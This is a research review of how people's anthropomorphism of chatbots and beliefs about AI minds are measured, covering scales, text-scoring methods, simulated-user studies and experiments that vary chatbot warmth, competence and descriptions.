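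Correlated ratings make it hard to separate ability from humanlike style. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that people who thought an AI assistant more intelligent also anthropomorphised it more. But when they randomly gave 270 Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, displaying three made it seem more versatile without reliably raising anthropomorphism. The correlation therefore doesn't show that ability makes a machine seem human. The experiment is also only weak evidence that ability has no such effect, because summarising, tagging and fact-checking a post are modest abilities.

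Newer scales fix some of these faults. Ho and MacDorman's Perceived Humanness Index, an alternative to Godspeed's anthropomorphism subscale, has six word pairs and covers only humanlike appearance. The Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation Scale has 16 items on sociability, animacy, agency and disturbance. The Anthropomorphic Response measure, a ten-item scale for AI agents, covers connection, helpfulness, trust, empathy and satisfaction. Phillips and de Visser warn that some of these overlap with the effects of anthropomorphism. A user can trust a chatbot and be satisfied with it without thinking it is humanlike.

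### Scoring sentences about AI

People may reveal in their choice of words what they would not endorse on a questionnaire. AnthroScore is a method that estimates whether a sentence presents something as human, by testing whether "he" or "she" would fit in its place better than "it". Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, who used it to score metaphors for AI that they had collected from Americans, give the formula:

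AnthroScore = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

To score the sentence "AI is a teacher", the program first hides the word "AI", leaving "___ is a teacher". RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then gives every possible word a probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.50 for "he", 0.30 for "she" and 0.02 for "it". A human pronoun is then 40 times as likely as "it", so the score is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. A score above zero means the sentence presents AI as human. For "AI is a library", the three probabilities might be 0.01, 0.01 and 0.50, for a score of about −3.2.

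With this method, researchers don't have to ask people about free will or consciousness, so nobody has to worry about sounding irrational. Researchers can also apply it to old texts, and they can score texts from different years the same way by using the same version of RoBERTa.

But the score depends on the noun a person picks, which can be a poor guide to belief. "AI is a thief" would score as human, although the writer may only mean that companies trained it on other people's work. "AI is a brain" would probably score as non-human because "it is a brain" sounds more natural, even though people think with brains. AnthroScore also works only on text *about* a machine. A user who types "Do you care about me?" calls the chatbot "you", so the program has no "AI" or "it" to hide.

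### Who attributes a mind to whom

In November 2026, a team at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for conversations themselves. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, label each message according to whose mind it refers to. There are four possibilities, shown here with the team's examples:

| Direction | Example |
|---|---|
| User to self | "I'm feeling optimistic!" |
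| User to assistant | "What do you think?" |
| Assistant to self | "I think that's smart" |
| Assistant to user | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" |

Under the rules for attributions from user to assistant, coders count questions about whether the assistant understands a person, but not "Can you tell me the capital of Peru?", which only requests information. They don't count thanks or ordinary praise. They count confiding if the user treats the assistant as a listener, as in "I haven't told anyone this". They also count denials, because they score the language whether or not the assistant has the mental state in question. On a plain reading of that rule, "I know you don't really care" would be an attribution of mind.

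The rate of mental-state words in a message barely predicted whether the message attributed a mind to the assistant. Its score was 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

Two trained people coded eight conversations, using the first five to settle the rules. On the last three, they agreed closely about attributions to the assistant, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The team then had GPT-6.1 Terra label a larger sample using the rules, and trained a smaller model on those labels to code everything else. The smaller model codes about 140 messages a second, which is fast enough for very large collections. But the comparison with human coders used only 30 user messages. About six of them contained an attribution, and the smaller model found four of those.

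The team tried the method on simulated users, which are language models instructed to behave like people with particular traits. Simulation lets researchers randomly assign traits such as loneliness or anxiety, which they can't do with real people, by adding lines like "you miss being listened to" to the prompt. The final analysis covered 21,840 conversations of up to ten exchanges, with four models playing the users and three styles of assistant. About 34% of the simulated users' messages attributed a mind to the assistant.

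Some results fit the three-factor theory. The share of messages containing such attributions was about 10 percentage points higher for a simulated user who lacked company than for an ordinary one, and about 8 points higher for one with a strong need to understand and predict. The increase was largest, at 13 points, for a user who feared being abandoned. The results for knowledge fit the theory less well, because the share was higher both for users described as having little experience of AI (by 5 points) and for those with a lot (by nearly 4).

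The assistant's style had almost no effect on how often users attributed a mind to it. A sycophantic assistant put the user's comfort first and went along with whatever the user said. The share of its messages in which it attributed a mind to itself was 15 percentage points higher than for a neutral assistant, but its users' attributions rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. Giving the assistant facts about the user from supposed earlier sessions raised users' attributions by 3 points, partly because some users asked how it knew those facts. With three of the four user models, attributions peaked in the second exchange and then declined, often because the conversation moved on to the task.

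### Why simulated users can't settle the matter

These numbers measure how language models behave when told to play a person. A model given the instruction "you miss being listened to" is likely to produce requests for a listener, whether or not a lonely human would make them. Something similar happened in one check, where the team described users as having plenty of good company. One model, OSim-8B, made 11 points more attributions than with the ordinary description, although the theory predicts fewer. It had been repeating words from its instructions, and the increase nearly vanished in the conversations where the team could remove those repetitions.

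The results also depend on which model plays the user. Fear of abandonment raised attributions by 24 points with Claude Haiku 5.5 but by less than 2 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and no trait had a significant effect with all four models. If the simulated users were a good stand-in for people, the choice of model shouldn't matter this much.

The finding about style is the riskiest to apply to real users. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to people than to simulated users. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer style did make AI assistants seem more conscious to real people. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because the trial varied warmth and collected ratings, while the simulations varied sycophancy and coded messages. But only the trial provides evidence about what people think. The simulations are more useful for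 choosing what to test on people, as Yan and colleagues recommend, and the coding rules could be applied to real users' messages now.

### Disposition, impression, wording and conduct

The student who apologised to her chatbot for hurting it could get a different result on each measure. She would probably score low on the IDAQ if she thinks it absurd that a television has emotions. On Godspeed, she might rate the chatbot as natural and lifelike but unconscious. She might write "AI is a tool" in a message to a friend, which AnthroScore would rate as non-human. Her apology would count as an attribution of mind under the message-coding rules, because it refers to the chatbot's hurt feelings.

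| Measure | What it captures | What could raise the score without a new false belief |
|---|---|---|
| IDAQ | disposition: a general tendency | picturing a newer machine as "the average computer" |
| Godspeed anthropomorphism subscale | impression: how human one system seems | noticing that its prose has become more natural |
| AnthroScore | wording: how people describe AI | choosing a human metaphor, such as "thief" |
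| Message coding | conduct: how users treat the assistant in conversation | asking "What do you think?" because it gets a useful answer |

Conduct may be the hardest of these to interpret as chatbots improve. Users had no good reason to ask ELIZA for its opinion, but they can sensibly ask a capable assistant which of two job offers looks better, and "What do you think?" is the normal way to ask. As chatbots' judgements become more useful, users will have more reason to ask such questions, even if their beliefs about the chatbot's mind stay the same. Researchers could partly allow for this by leaving out requests for the assistant's view. Yan and colleagues did so in one check, and it roughly halved the effect of fear of abandonment among their simulated users.

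Nobody yet knows how far a change in users' behavior or wording indicates a change in their beliefs. Yan and colleagues did not test this connection, and Mao and colleagues cite a study in which training changed people's anthropomorphic language but not their ratings of how human the system was. Researchers could test the connection by coding real users' messages and, soon afterwards, asking the same users how likely they think it is that the chatbot has feelings.

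## Social presence, and why people respond socially to machines

A user can treat a machine as company while knowing exactly what it is. Communication researchers have studied this by asking people how strongly they felt that somebody else was there, and by observing whether people follow ordinary social rules, such as politeness, with a computer. Anyone measuring whether chatbots distort users' beliefs could easily mistake either response for a false belief.

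### From a property of the medium to a feeling in the user

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being during mediated communication. *Social Presence* (Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich, 2021) traces the idea to Short, Williams and Christie, who in 1976 were studying how businesses used telecommunications. They defined it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the salience of the relationship, but they also called it "a quality of the medium itself". On this view, a telephone call has more social presence than a letter, whoever is calling. They had people rate each medium on four seven-point scales: unsociable–sociable, insensitive–sensitive, cold–warm and impersonal–personal.

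Kreijns and colleagues object that these ratings measure attitudes to the medium, but the theory was about how real the other person seems. A woman might think the telephone is a cold way to talk and still feel close to her sister while using it.

Other researchers doubted that the medium determines how much social presence people feel. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, describe Joseph Walther's argument that people adapt to the medium they have, so two people who only type to each other can, given more time, become as intimate as two who meet in person. Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003), in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, defined presence as a "sense of being with another". For Biocca, this sense depends on how easily a person seems to have access to the other's intelligence and intentions. An earlier definition by his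 group allowed the other to be an artificial being.

Social presence became useful for studying chatbots once researchers treated it as part of the user's experience rather than a property of the medium. They can now ask whether a warm chatbot felt more like company than a cold one in the same text window. If presence belonged to the medium, the two would have the same amount.

### The Networked Minds scale

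Biocca's group turned the new definition into a questionnaire, the Networked Minds scale. *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence* (Harms and Biocca, 2004) tested a version in which most statements come in mirrored pairs. One pair for co-presence is "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) noticed me". One pair for attention is "I remained focused on (my partner) throughout our interaction" and the same statement with the roles reversed.

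Harms and Biocca gave 100 such statements to 240 students and kept the 36 that worked best. Each student had spent about five minutes getting to know someone they thought was another student but who was actually a member of the research team. Each pair met face to face, typed on AOL Instant Messenger or talked by video. The table gives the average score, from 1 to 7, for each of the scale's six components.

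| Component | What it covers | Face to face | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | awareness of the other, and of the other's awareness | 5.11 | 4.50 | 4.53 |
| Attention | how far each attends to the other | 4.93 | 4.41 | 4.39 |
| Message understanding | whether each understands what the other means | 4.41 | 4.46 | 4.08 |
| Emotional understanding | whether each can tell how the other feels | 5.08 | 4.82 | 4.42 |
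| Emotional interdependence | whether each one's mood affects the other's | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.59 |
| Behavioural interdependence | whether each one's actions depend on the other's | 4.25 | 3.45 | 3.47 |

In-person meetings scored reliably higher than text and video combined on every component except message understanding and emotional interdependence. But text did as well as video on four components and better on the other two, the opposite of what the theory predicted. Either the scale is insensitive to differences between media, as Harms and Biocca suggest, or the theory is wrong about those differences. Familiarity may also have helped text, because over 95% of the students had used instant messaging and most had never used the video program. People can feel fairly strong presence through typed words alone, which are all that many chatbots offer.

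*Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2* recommends the scale for interactions with artificially intelligent agents as well as with people. But its statements are harder to interpret when the partner is a program. A user who agrees that a chatbot "remained focused on me" may only mean, correctly, that it kept to the subject. Agreeing with statements about emotional understanding comes closer to believing that the chatbot has a mind, though a user could also agree because the chatbot correctly described her mood. None of the six components measures whether users believe their partner is human or conscious.

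Presence could rise with either ability or humanlike style. Oh and colleagues reviewed 233 findings from 152 studies, many of them on virtual characters that predate today's language models. Characters that met the user's gaze, which is a matter of style, usually produced more presence, but three tests found no effect from making images more photorealistic. More interactive systems also tended to produce more presence, and responding appropriately to what a user does takes some ability.

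### Politeness to a computer tutor

In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues began testing whether people apply social rules to computers. Their theory became known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. One experiment used people's tendency to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes an experiment in which the experimenter told each student that a desktop computer would teach them, test them and mark their answers. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, and students rated how much they already knew about each one. They thought the program was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20. After a 12-question test, the program told every student that they had got eight right and displayed messages praising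 the computer's performance as a tutor. The messages used "this computer" and never "I", and the program had no face or voice.

The student then rated the teaching and the marking on 21 adjectives, such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten students did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The same-computer ratings also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign that students were telling white lies. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, an article on health apps, the paper ratings were also less positive than those on the same computer, and students denied in interviews that they had been polite to the computer.

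The students may have been responding to an unseen programmer rather than to the computer, a possibility that *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) considers for computer users in general. The politeness experiment partly answers this. The same programmers were presumably behind both computers, so a student who wanted to spare their feelings had as much reason to be kind when using the computer in the other room.

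### Social habits without belief

Nass and Moon (2000) explained such results as mindless behaviour. Politeness and reciprocity are overlearned, meaning that people have practised them so often that a few cues can trigger them without any thought about whether they fit the situation. A diner who answers "You too" when the waiter says "Enjoy your meal" does not believe that the waiter is about to eat. Nass and Moon rejected the explanations that people were polite because they thought the computer had human characteristics or because they were deliberately treating it as a person. *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction* likewise summarises the original claim as saying that people respond socially to computers despite knowing that computers have no feelings or selves.

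Nass also gave an explanation that gives belief a larger role. In a book with Byron Reeves, which Heyselaar quotes, he argued that human brains evolved in a world where almost all rich social behaviour came from other people. People therefore automatically "accept what seems to be real as in fact real", and doubt takes effort. A user might briefly take the machine for a social being before correcting herself, whereas Nass and Moon's account doesn't require her to have any thoughts about what the machine is. Researchers could test for this brief belief by making some users answer questions about a chatbot's mind within a second or two. If those users were more likely than others to say that it has feelings, that would support Reeves and Nass's explanation.

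On either account, an observer can't tell from social behaviour alone whether someone believes a chatbot has a mind. Someone who saw only the student's apology to her chatbot could not tell whether she apologised because she thought she had hurt it or out of habit.

### The desktop replication

Reeves and Nass held that the automatic response occurs in everyone, regardless of age or knowledge. Heyselaar tested this in 2022 by repeating the politeness experiment, without the paper version, with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Ratings averaged 5.7 whether participants entered them on the computer they were rating or on a different one, and ratings entered on the computer being rated were no less varied.

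The two results are too far apart for chance to be a good explanation. The original difference works out at about 1.6 standard deviations, but with ten students in each group the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.6. The replication's estimate was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about 0.35 either way, so it could have missed a slight politeness effect but not one as large as the original experiment suggested. Mao and colleagues cite the replication as finding "narrower evidence" for CASA, but it found no evidence of politeness to a desktop computer.

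Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The students of the early 1990s used computers every day, but mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught and praised them was new. She notes that researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text-based system in 2003 or to robots in 2021. If she is right, social responses to today's chatbots should also fade as people get used to them.

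It is hard to decide what counts as novel. Robots are on both sides of Heyselaar's comparison, and she classes the talking assistant Alexa, in a 2020 study, as novel. Her list of successful replications also includes a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones, which were already familiar by then. Unless researchers measure novelty separately, for instance by asking participants how often they have used such a device, they can fit the novelty explanation to almost any result.

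Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants were polite in both rooms. People now expect computers to share data, so they may have assumed that the first computer would have access to what they typed on the second. The averages fit this explanation, because both are close to the 5.6 that the original students gave when they were supposedly being polite, and well above the 4.5 they gave in the other room. Dutch students in 2022 may simply rate things more generously than Stanford students did, so this is only a hint. A version in which one group answered on paper, which the computers couldn't access, could test the explanation.

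Even if the novelty explanation is right, less politeness would not show that beliefs have become more accurate, because the original students may already have known that the computer had no feelings, as Nass and Moon thought.

### The same behaviour with a different label

Researchers can separate the effect of what a machine does from the effect of what people think it is by keeping its behaviour constant and changing only the label. In a typical experiment, everyone meets the same computer-controlled character. The researchers tell half the participants that a program controls it and the other half that a person does. In this literature, a character controlled by a person is an avatar and one controlled by a program is an agent.

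Fox, Ahn and colleagues (2015), in *Avatars Versus Agents*, combined such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found that avatars had more social influence than agents. But Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* that the meta-analysis pooled feelings, opinions, task performance and bodily reactions into one measure of influence, so the overall result doesn't show which of these depends on the label.

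Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) analysed each type of outcome separately in a meta-analysis of 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. People who thought a human was in control reported more social presence, by 0.65 standard deviations. In a random pair with one participant from each group, the one who believed in a human controller would report more presence about 68% of the time. People also judged the character somewhat more favourably if they thought it was human-controlled (by 0.30 standard deviations), but their behaviour towards it did not differ reliably. Felnhofer and colleagues conclude that labelling a character as human-controlled affects deliberate responses but not automatic ones, which fits Nass and Moon's account.

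In these experiments, believing that a person was there made the character feel more present. So if users who report strong presence are also more likely to think that a chatbot is human, the belief may have produced the presence.

*Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?*, a 2025 critique of this research, gives a reason for caution. Its authors note that 19 of the 20 studies relied on a false cover story, and that few researchers in the field properly check whether participants believe theirs. Suppose a share s of the "human" group sees through the story and behaves like the other group. Then:

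observed difference = (1 − s) × real difference

If 40% of participants see through the story, a real difference of 0.30 in behaviour shrinks to 0.18 and becomes easier to miss. Disbelief alone can't explain the whole pattern, since it would shrink the difference in presence by the same proportion. But participants who see through the story may still guess what the researchers want, and they can go along with it more easily on a questionnaire than in their automatic behaviour. That would raise the presence scores and leave behaviour unchanged. Asking participants at the end who they thought was in control would help to settle this and would also record their identity beliefs.

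Another warning in the critique is that responses to a machine can look social without being social. In a game called Cyberball, the other players stop throwing the ball to the participant, who then reports distress even if she knows a computer controls them. She may feel rejected, or she may be frustrated at having nothing to do, and one of the main questionnaires includes a question about frustration.

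### Judging machines differently but confiding as much

Zhou and colleagues combined 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, in which people dealt with either a machine or a human that performed the task equally well. They analysed each kind of response separately. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means a lower score with the machine.

| Response | Machine compared with human | 95% range | Studies |
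|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting the partner with intentional action | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Behaving generously or helpfully | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Holding the partner responsible | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Social presence | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 | 9 |
| Trusting the partner, as shown by behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Disclosing personal information | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 | 9 |

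People told machines as much about themselves as they told humans, but thought the machines were much less capable of intentional action. So a user who confides in a chatbot may still think it is very unlike a person. People were less generous to machines, however, for example sharing less with them in games where they divided up money. What people think they are dealing with therefore seems to affect some kinds of behavior more than others.

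The difference in presence is small, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it depends on how they handle results the original studies left out. It is less than half the size of the difference found in virtual reality, although the two analyses cover different studies and settings. Neither analysis supports the idea that people feel presence only when they think a human is there.

Machines also compared better with humans when people interacted with them than when people only imagined doing so. In studies where participants imagined an encounter from a written description, machines scored 0.71 standard deviations lower than humans on qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to a customer's needs. In studies with a real interaction, there was no clear difference (machines scored 0.08 higher, within the margin of error). People may expect a machine to be a worse partner than it turns out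 to be, but the two groups of studies also measured different qualities, so the comparison is rough.

These averages cannot show erosion, because they combine scripted programs, machines secretly operated by researchers and newer AI systems from two decades of research.

### Does presence lead to false beliefs?

Feeling a social presence is different from believing that one is talking to a person, and either can occur without the other. A user may feel strongly that someone is there without ever doubting that he is typing to a machine, while the bank's customer may feel hardly any presence and still think that "Maya" is an employee. A high presence score therefore does not mean that a user is mistaken about what he is talking to, and a rise in presence does not count as erosion.

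Presence could still cause erosion, because a user who feels every night that someone is listening might come to believe it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing this, since it measured something like presence alongside beliefs about consciousness. Each week, participants rated how connected and understood they felt and how aware the AI seemed of their thoughts and feelings. These ratings were about 10 points higher out of 100 with the warm versions of the AI than with the cold ones. The gap in belief that AI is conscious was about half as large.

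That is what one would expect if warmth made people feel understood, and feeling understood made them believe the chatbot had a mind. But warmth could also affect feeling understood and belief separately, for instance if people took a chatbot's talk of its own feelings as evidence that it had some. The timing doesn't clearly support the first explanation either. The sense of being understood declined over the four weeks, yet the people whose beliefs differed at the end were those who had four weeks of conversations. Perhaps the total amount of social presence matters more than its level in the final week. Belief wasn't measured earlier, so there is no way to tell from the data whether it grew as the feeling of being understood faded.

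Another obstacle is that some presence questions overlap with questions about whether the AI has a mind. Someone who says that an AI is aware of her feelings has partly said that it has a mind, so her answers to the two sets of questions will tend to agree whether or not one causes the other. A cleaner test would measure presence using only statements about the user's own experience, such as "I noticed (my partner)". It would ask separately about beliefs concerning the AI's identity and mind, before the first conversation and again at intervals, to see whether presence rises before beliefs change.

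## Experiments that vary ability, style and disclosure

Experimenters can separate the effects of ability and humanlike style by changing one feature of a chatbot, or one thing they tell people about it, and randomly assigning people to the different versions. Most of these experiments last a single sitting, and few vary ability.

### Names, emojis and warmth

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o. The researchers told everyone that they were talking to a language model, and varied two aspects of its style, design and sociability. One design had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language and replies of varying speed and length, while the other had a robot emoji and quick, neutral, uniform replies.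 The more sociable version was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

Combining the two changes gave four versions, with about 600 people using each. This 2 × 2 factorial design shows the effect of each change and whether the two strengthen or weaken each other. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on ten attributes. The table compares the "humanlike" ratings of the other three versions with those of the plainest.

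| Version | Change in "humanlike" rating |
|---|---|
| Humanlike design only | +0.204 |
| Sociable manner only | +0.181 |
| Both | +0.386 |

The two effects are additive and together come to about a tenth of the scale's range. Ratings rose significantly on seven of the ten attributes, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness.

The study was large enough for its result on consciousness to be informative. The published statistics imply that "humanlike" ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If consciousness ratings varied as much, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise equivalent to five points out of 100, which is the gap in belief that Kirk and colleagues found after four weeks. It could easily have missed a rise of two or three points. Consciousness ratings had also been high in the team's first study, so they may have had less room to rise.

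The effect on "humanlike" ratings was statistically significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This is weak evidence that the countries differ. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so even if the true effect were 0.386 everywhere, it would reach significance in a given country only about 62% of the time. We would then expect between three and four significant results out of six, which is close to the three observed.

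The effect on self-reported trust also differed between countries. More humanlike versions increased it in Brazil, while one of them reduced it in Japan. But the team made 108 such comparisons (three versions, six outcomes and six countries), and about five would be significant by chance alone. Across all countries combined, people entrusted the same amount to the most and least humanlike chatbots in a money game, although they sent more messages to the most humanlike one.

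### Which passages seem conscious

Perhaps only some of a chatbot's humanlike features make it seem conscious. For *Identifying Features That Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-Based AI*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025) took 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a model released in 2024. Three researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, including empathy, fluency, logical reasoning and knowledge. Then 123 South Koreans, who knew that an AI had written the passages, rated how conscious it seemed in each.

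The team fitted a separate statistical model for each participant to find which features predicted that person's ratings. The models for 82 people were reliable enough to use. The AI's reflection on its own inner states raised the ratings of 39 people, and its expression of emotion raised those of 35. Displays of knowledge lowered the ratings of 39 people. Comșa notes that this last result seems to contradict theories that competence makes something appear more human, and suggests that very extensive knowledge may seem alien.

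Even the most influential features reliably affected fewer than a third of participants. Grouping people by the features that influenced them produced seven clusters. Fluency lowered the ratings in one cluster and raised them in another, so making a chatbot more fluent could have opposite effects on different users.

The team scored existing passages rather than writing matched ones, so the study did not vary the features experimentally. Passages full of knowledge were probably answers to factual questions, and those full of self-reflection were probably answers to questions about the AI's own nature, so the topic could explain some of the difference. A better test would give people two answers to the same question that differ only in whether the AI expresses an emotion.

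At the end of the study, 46% of participants rated the likelihood that the AI was conscious at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is weak evidence of what they believed before the study, because they were not asked then and had just read 99 passages with consciousness in mind. Participants who knew more about language models, or used them more often, gave higher ratings.

### Claims of suffering

The most direct cue a chatbot can give is to say that it has feelings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people played a game with GPT-4 and could earn more money by choosing to "harm" it. If they did, it described its pain at length and begged them to stop, and if they held back, it thanked them or wrote that it was relieved.

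On a 0–100 scale, participants judged how much the AI could suffer, with 100 meaning as much as a human can. The average rating rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 afterwards. Caviola concludes that even explicit claims of sentience have a limited effect on beliefs, because participants tended to see the claims as pretence.

The final rating is low, but the rise of 5.6 points is slightly larger than the 4.9-point gap that Kirk and colleagues found between warm and cold chatbots after four weeks. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough. In Caviola's account, the game had no comparison group that played with an AI that claimed no feelings, so some of the rise could have come from participants answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

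People's behavior changed more than their stated beliefs would suggest. *Moral Concern for AI* reports a game of this kind with 498 Americans, who generally doubted that AI can suffer. On average, they still chose to harm it in only 1.4 of three rounds, giving up money in the others, and they became less willing to harm it as the game went on. People may refuse because the pleas are unpleasant to read or because they think there is a small chance the pleas are sincere, so a researcher who counted refusals as evidence of belief would overestimate how many people think AI can suffer.

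### Competence without humanness

Some researchers study ability by instructing one model to behave more or less competently. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 to show three levels of warmth and three of competence. In this part of the study, 58 people tried all nine combinations, talking about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. The table shows how their ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the lowest and highest levels.

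| Increase in | Humanlike | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 | +3.02 |

Participants found the more competent chatbot much more useful, so they clearly noticed the differences in competence. They did not rate it as significantly more human, however (p = 0.23), and the margin of error of about 0.3 of a point makes a large effect unlikely. Most of the effect of warmth came between its lowest and middle levels, so making a moderately friendly chatbot warmer may not make it seem much more human.

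Of these experiments, this one separates competence from style most clearly, but it tests only how competent a chatbot seems. Gemini's underlying ability was the same throughout, and the less competent versions only simulated lower competence. Each person also saw all the versions, which made the contrasts more obvious than they would be to someone using one chatbot. A rating of how humanlike a chatbot seems does not show whether the person thinks it has feelings.

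The other half of the study shows how hard it is to separate ability from style. Kadambi and colleagues gave another 57 people a chatbot with varying levels of two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy meant working out what the user was feeling, and affective empathy meant appearing to share it. Cognitive empathy made the chatbot seem more human by 0.37 points, and affective empathy by 0.49. Appearing to share a feeling is mostly style, but working out what someone feels takes ability. If more capable models do this better, ability could make them seem more human after all.

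### Displayed and real ability

Mao and colleagues instead varied what people could see of their Reddit assistant's abilities. Displaying three functions rather than one had almost no effect on anthropomorphism. It made the assistant seem slightly more intelligent, but that effect was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Participants read text the researchers had prepared, shown in a panel beside a post, and did not converse with the assistant.

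Mao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect effects of about half a standard deviation. With 270 people, the margin of error for comparing one function with three is about a quarter of a standard deviation, or about six points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The study could therefore have missed an effect as large as those found for warmth after four weeks or for claims of suffering.

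Neither experiment used models that really differed in ability, but Volf and Frederiksen (2026) did in *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*. In their study, 19 people talked to an animated robot face that ran on three sizes of the same model, Qwen3-VL, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and models with more of them are generally more capable. All three had the same instructions to be friendly and funny and to keep replies short. After two minutes with each, participants showed no significant preference for the largest model in perceived intelligence, naturalness, enjoyment or humour.

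The conversations were two minutes of small talk with replies of under two sentences, so the largest model had little chance to show its ability. With 19 people, the study would usually miss any difference smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Each model was always paired with the same robot face colour, so a popular colour could have hidden a real difference. People who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model as more intelligent, and Volf and Frederiksen suggest that experience may help people notice ability. That analysis was one of two exploratory ones, and it concerns intelligence rather than consciousness.

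Experiments that compare weaker and stronger models in the same style are rare. None of the experiments described here both compared models that really differed in ability while controlling their style and asked users whether they thought the models were conscious. This gap is serious because the erosion hypothesis is partly a claim about ability.

### Comparisons that mix ability with style

Ordinary comparisons between models cannot fill this gap, because models differ in style as well as ability. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found that people tended to prefer replies from GPT-3.5 to those from GPT-4o, a later model that does better on most tests. In 60 replies on which the ratings differed, GPT-4o tended to be wordier and less engaging, which could explain the preference. Someone who knew only the models' release dates might attribute the preference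 to the difference in ability.

In *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026), people rated how human or machine-like texts seemed. GPT-4's texts seemed the most human, averaging 0.20 on a scale where lower means more human. The researchers concluded that people become worse at detecting AI as models become more capable, but the other models' scores do not support this. Mistral 7B, a small model, scored 0.44, while the far more capable GPT-4o scored 0.47. GPT-4's lead could be due to its ability, its style or the texts the researchers chose.

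Giving every model the same style instructions only partly solves the problem, because a more capable model may follow them better. The persona prompts in Turing tests have the same weakness. Weaker models' mistakes can also look like style. For example, Volf and Frederiksen suggest that users may take a small model's slightly misplaced reply for wit. So researchers need to check how humanlike each version's style is.

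### Describing the machine

Researchers can also keep the chatbot the same and change what people read about it. Banks and Li randomly gave each of 46 people one of two descriptions of Jackie, the Replika companion, before a 15-minute conversation. One said Jackie could "reflect" and had a "deep mind and emotion". The other said Jackie drew on a database and simulated social behaviour but had no mind or emotion.

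The descriptions had little detectable effect on beliefs about Jackie's mind. The team compared each person's earlier ratings of AI in general with their later ratings of Jackie on a seven-point scale. For experience, the average rating fell by 0.22 in the group that read the mindless description and rose by 0.11 in the other. This difference was not statistically significant, and a first check found no sign that the descriptions had changed people's impressions. The sample was so small that the study could easily have missed a real effect. The study also had no neutral description, so even a clear difference would not have shown which text caused it.

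Subtler wording seems to matter little, at least at first. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version that used anthropomorphic language, such as saying that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

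Hou and colleagues compared how the two groups' opinions changed on 13 measures, such as who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether AI will replace teachers. Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, favoured no effect on 12 of the measures and were unclear on the other. Another 97 people read articles warning of disaster from AI and became more pessimistic about its effect on society and about safety testing. So one reading session can change opinions, but the choice of words had no noticeable effect.

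None of the 13 measures covered beliefs about whether AI thinks or feels. A reader of the anthropomorphic version could have come to believe that language models have minds without changing her view of teachers' jobs. A writing task came closer to measuring such beliefs. Before and after reading the pages, people described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and the researchers counted the anthropomorphic phrases. Overall, the results were weak evidence that the wording of the pages made no difference to how people wrote.

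In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, people who read about a more intelligent AI expected it to be more moral. They trusted it more but also thought it more dangerous. Describing an AI as more intelligent may therefore affect how people judge its character, even if it does not make the machine seem more human.

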